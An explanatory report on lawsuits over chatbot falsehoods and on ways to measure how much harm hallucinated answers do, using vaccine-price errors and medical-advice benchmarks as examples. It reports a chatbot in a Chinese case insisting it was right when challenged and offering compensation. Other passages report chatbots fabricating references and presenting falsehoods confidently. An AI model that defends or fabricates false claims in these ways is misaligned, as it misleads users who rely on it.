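Claims against the companies that make chatbots have had mixed results. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money. The journalist had asked about a lawsuit that did not involve him. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, and the journalist did not believe the claim, soon established that it was false, and never published it. The court also found no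 proof of negligence or of any damage to Walters.

A regional court in Hamburg, Germany, was stricter in September 2025. It issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed on the social network X that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. The two cases differ in audience as well as legal system, since Grok's claim was public and only one sceptical reader saw ChatGPT's.

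A Chinese case reported in January 2026 tested whether a chatbot's promise binds its developer. The chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus. When the user challenged it, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the user's claim. It held that an AI system cannot make commitments of its own, and that the developer had not adopted this one. It also found that the developer had taken reasonable steps to warn users and reduce errors, and that the user had not shown any actual loss.

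That outcome is compatible with the Air Canada ruling. The airline's chatbot described the airline's own refund rule to a customer about to buy from it, and he lost money by relying on the answer. The Chinese developer ran a general-purpose assistant, and the user lost nothing by believing it. Someone who gets a false vaccine price from a general-purpose chatbot is closer to the Chinese user's position, and would probably find it harder to recover money than someone who got the wrong price from their pharmacy's own chatbot.

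None of these rulings settles what a business can do when a search engine invents its prices. In a closer case, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove that, it will have the evidence of financial harm that was missing in the Georgia and Hangzhou cases. The suit was still pending at the end of 2025.

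## Measuring severity and what readers notice

A chatbot that gets the price of Shingrix wrong by $5 has made one error. So has a chatbot that tells an insured patient to expect a $485 bill when the patient would pay nothing. An error rate counts the two equally, although the second patient may go without the vaccine. To estimate harm, a tester has to weight each type of error by its consequences:

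expected harm per answer = Σ (frequency of an error type × average cost of that type)

The average cost covers everyone who receives the error, including readers who notice it and lose nothing.

### Fewer errors but more harm

Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 questions about the price of Shingrix. The counts and costs below are invented.

| Type of error | Cost per error | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
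|---|---|---|---|
| Price about $6 too low | $6 | 90 errors | 5 errors |
| Nonexistent $75 refund | $75 | 10 errors | 5 errors |
| Price so high that the patient skips the vaccine | $1,000 | 0 errors | 10 errors |
| Total errors | | 100 | 20 |
| Total harm | | $1,290 | $10,405 |
| Expected harm per answer | | $1.29 | $10.41 |

Chatbot B makes a fifth as many errors as chatbot A but does about eight times as much harm. Nearly all of that harm comes from the ten patients who skip the vaccine, at an assumed cost of $1,000 each. That figure doesn't need to be exact, because B does more harm than A whenever a skipped vaccination costs more than $88.50.

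### Physicians' ratings of harmful advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses physicians' ratings to measure the severity of errors in medical advice. Its benchmark has 100 clinical cases based on questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Three physicians independently rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. A good answer should include actions rated 7 or more and leave out those rated 3 or less. Leaving out an action rated 7, 8 or 9 is a mild, moderate or severe omission, and recommending one rated 3, 2 or 1 is a mild, moderate or severe error of commission.

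The newest version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. In tests from mid-2026, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. For comparison, recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are not hallucinations because the model has stated nothing false. If the same split held for the worst system, harmful recommendations would account for at most about 5 of its 24.6 percentage points. Even a harmful recommendation need not involve an invented fact. For example, after a cancer patient reacted dangerously to an infusion, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt "a reasonable approach", which is bad judgement but contains little that a fact-checker could correct.

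Some of the omissions may be less serious than the label suggests. Wu and colleagues found that their automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might arrange anyway.

The harm from omissions also varies with the topic, so an average over all topics can hide large differences. *IatroBench* (2026) scores this harm from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 averaged 0 in one "Golden Hour" scenario but 3.2 in one on harm reduction. Four of the other five models scored 0.2 or less in that harm reduction scenario.

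Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance among the physicians on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they count three ratings as concordant if they span no more than three points. Physicians who rate an action 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as concordant. They agree that an answer should include the action, but disagree on whether its omission is mild, moderate or severe. By a stricter measure, 84% of the ratings were identical or nearly so. To limit the effect of disagreement, the researchers called an error severe only if all three physicians did.

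The overall score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so they are not estimates of how much worse a severe error is for a patient. The physicians rated only medical harm, not financial harm, so a wrong price would not have counted.

### An audit that used leading questions

For an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues gave Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 prompts each in February 2025. The prompts covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they rated a response problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional guidance.

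Two experts in each field graded the responses. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 124 of the 250 responses (49.6%) were problematic, including 49 (19.6%) that were highly problematic. The other 30% were somewhat problematic. These are not hallucination rates, because the experts also marked down incomplete answers and false balance between scientific and unscientific claims.

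The researchers designed the prompts to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists some of the prompts. "Which supplements are best for overall health?" assumes that some supplements are worth taking, and "What are the risks of vaccinating my children?" asks about the risks but not the benefits. Measuring the effect of this wording would require asking the same chatbots neutral versions of the same questions.

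The format of the question mattered too. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic responses but only 51 of the 126 sound ones. Of the five subjects, vaccines got the best responses.

BMJ Group reports that Grok gave highly problematic responses to 29 of its 50 prompts, but that count probably includes somewhat problematic responses too. If all 29 were highly problematic, the other four chatbots combined would have given only 20 such responses, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that overall quality did not differ significantly between chatbots.

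No chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references, partly because some citations were fabricated. The median completeness score was 40%, but a real reference with missing details also counts as incomplete, so the score doesn't measure how many references were invented. The results are also dated, since Hedrih identifies the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which first appeared in 2022.

### How reliable an answer seems to its reader

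Expert grades describe what could happen if someone followed the advice. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, a questionnaire that researchers in Austria and Switzerland first released in March 2026, focuses on the reader. Its makers argue that noticing and discounting a false claim differs from acting on it, even though annotators would give the claim the same label in both cases.

The questionnaire has ten statements in five pairs. Readers rate each from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and the score for a pair is

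(rating of the positive statement − rating of the negative statement) ÷ 4

Someone who agrees that an answer was reliable (+1) and strongly disagrees that the chatbot often made things up (−2) gives the answer a factual accuracy score of 0.75. The overall score is the average of the five pairs' scores and runs from −1 to +1.

| Dimension | Positive statement, in brief | Negative statement, in brief | Mean score |
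|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The response was reliable | The model often produced false information | 0.34 |
| Source reliability | Sources were easy to find and verify | The model omitted or invented sources | 0.18 |
| Logical coherence | The reasoning was logical and supported | The reasoning had unfounded steps | 0.31 |
| Deceptiveness | False information was easy to recognise | The model presented falsehoods confidently | 0.09 |
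| Responsiveness | I could get more accurate answers by asking | The model ignored me and repeated falsehoods | 0.29 |

The scores come from 193 adults with no professional AI background, who each tried two of five chatbots in late 2025. They asked questions whose answers they knew or could easily check, and trick questions about people or events that did not exist. They rated the chatbots lowest on whether falsehoods were easy to recognise. Ratings were consistent across the ten statements (Cronbach's alpha 0.87, where 1 is the maximum), but this shows only that people who rated one statement favourably tended to rate the others favourably too.

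The researchers have not yet compared the scores with a measured error rate. They propose a study to do this and say the scale needs a new name or structure if its correlation with factual precision is below 0.20. The match will probably be imperfect, because readers can't report errors they miss. Someone who believes that Shingrix costs $185 will probably give the chatbot a high score. The statement about recognising false information has the same weakness, since readers can judge only the falsehoods they noticed.

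### How often people catch a false answer

Researchers who know which answers are false can measure the errors that readers miss. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system had supplied an answer to each question, and half its answers were wrong. Participants could open any sources it listed, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

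| What the AI gave | People who answered correctly when the AI was right | People who answered correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

People accepted between 68% and 83% of the false answers. The AI did not cause all of these mistakes, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly without help. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, whereas sources made them less likely to accept false answers.

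However, most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may be more likely to open them, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

People also answered correctly more often when a false explanation included figures that disproved it (30.3% of the time, against 16.7% for consistent false explanations). A reader might similarly notice a total that doesn't match the price per dose, but an answer that gives only the wrong price, $185, contains no other figure to check it against.

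Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, divided 192 people with university degrees into four groups of 48. Everyone got eight difficult medical questions with AI answers and could search Google. The group that saw no sign of how uncertain the model was still accepted about 52% of the false answers and 83% of the true ones. The search tool may explain the lower acceptance of false answers, but the questions and participants were different too.

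The other three groups also saw how uncertain the model was, each in a different display. The effect depended on the display.

- A single score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own decisions.
- Separate scores for each step of the reasoning also lowered their confidence, and made them check less. They opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any scores.
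- Highlighting individual uncertain words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. The scores came from GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such estimates are often overconfident. More accurate scores might have worked better, but the results suggest that displaying uncertainty does not necessarily make readers more careful.

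Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a set of cards explaining the risks of using chatbots for health information. The cards lowered trust, especially when they were specific to health, but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The study measured attitudes, so it can't show whether the cards would help people catch more errors.

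Readers' knowledge of the subject also affects which errors they notice. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students mostly noticed hallucinations in coding and technical topics. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. Few people know what a vaccine should cost, so price errors are probably among the harder ones to notice.

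### Checking in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied saved chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 rather than running an experiment, in which people know they are being watched. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their 368,644 replies to checkable claims or recommendations.

That figure is not the share of errors people catch, because users sometimes dispute correct answers, and some check a website without mentioning it in the chat. The researchers also excluded answers that got no reply, so someone who asks for a price, reads "$185" and closes the window would not appear in the data.

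Users had little to check in the conversations. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The saved records may be missing some links that users saw.

Surveys give a rougher picture of how often people check AI answers. *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, a press release carried by the National Law Review, reports that 17.4% of AI users said they always verified its information and 46% said they checked the sources it cited. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* cites a Reuters Institute survey in 27 markets, in which 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to original sources. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and many people don't use chatbots for news. In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 75% of US adults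 said they never did.

Asking people how often they encounter hallucinations is even less informative. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced one, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. The 18% may include people who believed every false answer they received.

### Combining expert grades with readers' behaviour

An expert with the CDC's price list can see that $185 is too low, but may disagree with a colleague about how much the error matters. A reader without the list can judge only whether $185 sounds right, so a high rating from readers may reflect plausibility as much as truth.

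Expected harm needs both kinds of evidence, because the average cost of an error depends on how many readers believe it:

average cost = share of readers who act on the error × cost to each of them

Suppose a chatbot gives the price of a ten-dose pack, $2,426.67, as the price of one dose. The error is $2,184, far larger than the $57.67 error in the $185 answer. But if 95% of readers find the pack price absurd and look up the correct one, while 80% accept $185, the smaller error will mislead 16 times as many people. The larger error could still do more harm overall if the few who believe it give up on the vaccine.

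Professional readers can also change the outcome. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI assistance, but often left out good recommendations the AI had made. The potential harm of an AI answer is therefore not enough to predict what will happen to the patient.

### A severity scale for wrong prices

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a framework in which several language models grade medical answers, includes economic harm among its dimensions. A scale for vaccine prices would need more specific criteria.

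| Criterion | What to record | Shingrix example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The dollar error and the relative error | $140 is $102.67 too low |
| Direction | Whether the buyer expects to pay too much or too little | $329.09 may put a buyer off, while $140 may leave one short at the pharmacy |
| Reversibility | Whether the buyer learns the truth before paying | A buyer sees the real price at the counter, but may discover that a refund doesn't exist only after both doses |
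| Effect on vaccination | Whether the error could make someone delay or skip a dose | An insured patient who would pay nothing stays away after reading "$185" |
| Noticeability | Whether the reader has a reason to doubt the answer | A wrong total is easier to spot than an outdated price |

Measuring severity only by the size of the price error would miss the nonexistent refund, because the price given with it is correct. The direction of the error is also an ambiguous measure, because a price that is too high may stop someone from booking, and one that is too low may send them to a pharmacy where they can't afford the dose.

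These criteria could support three grades. An error is mild if the buyer learns the right price in time and loses almost nothing, moderate if the buyer loses money or makes a wasted trip but still gets vaccinated, and severe if the buyer skips the vaccine or delays it for a long time. At least two people should grade each error without knowing which model made it. The tester should report how often the graders agreed on the grade, separately from how often they agreed that the price was wrong.

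Graders can't tell from an answer how many people would skip the vaccine because of it. Researchers could estimate this by showing randomly chosen groups different prices, telling them the prices are hypothetical, and asking whether they would book. People may not do what they say they would, so clinic records would be better evidence where they exist.

The weights also need to be chosen carefully, because they can change the ranking. In the example of the two chatbots, the three types of error correspond to mild, moderate and severe. With the NOHARM weights of 1, 8 and 24, chatbot A scores 170 and chatbot B scores 285, so B is worse. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, A scores 110 and B scores 45, so A is worse. A tester should therefore publish the number of errors at each level of severity, so that readers can apply their own weights.

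Evaluators should rate abstentions on the same severity scale as hallucinations. A patient who reads "I don't have a current price" may lose five minutes phoning a pharmacy, or may give up on the vaccine. If evaluators rated every abstention as harmless, a chatbot that never answered would get a perfect score.
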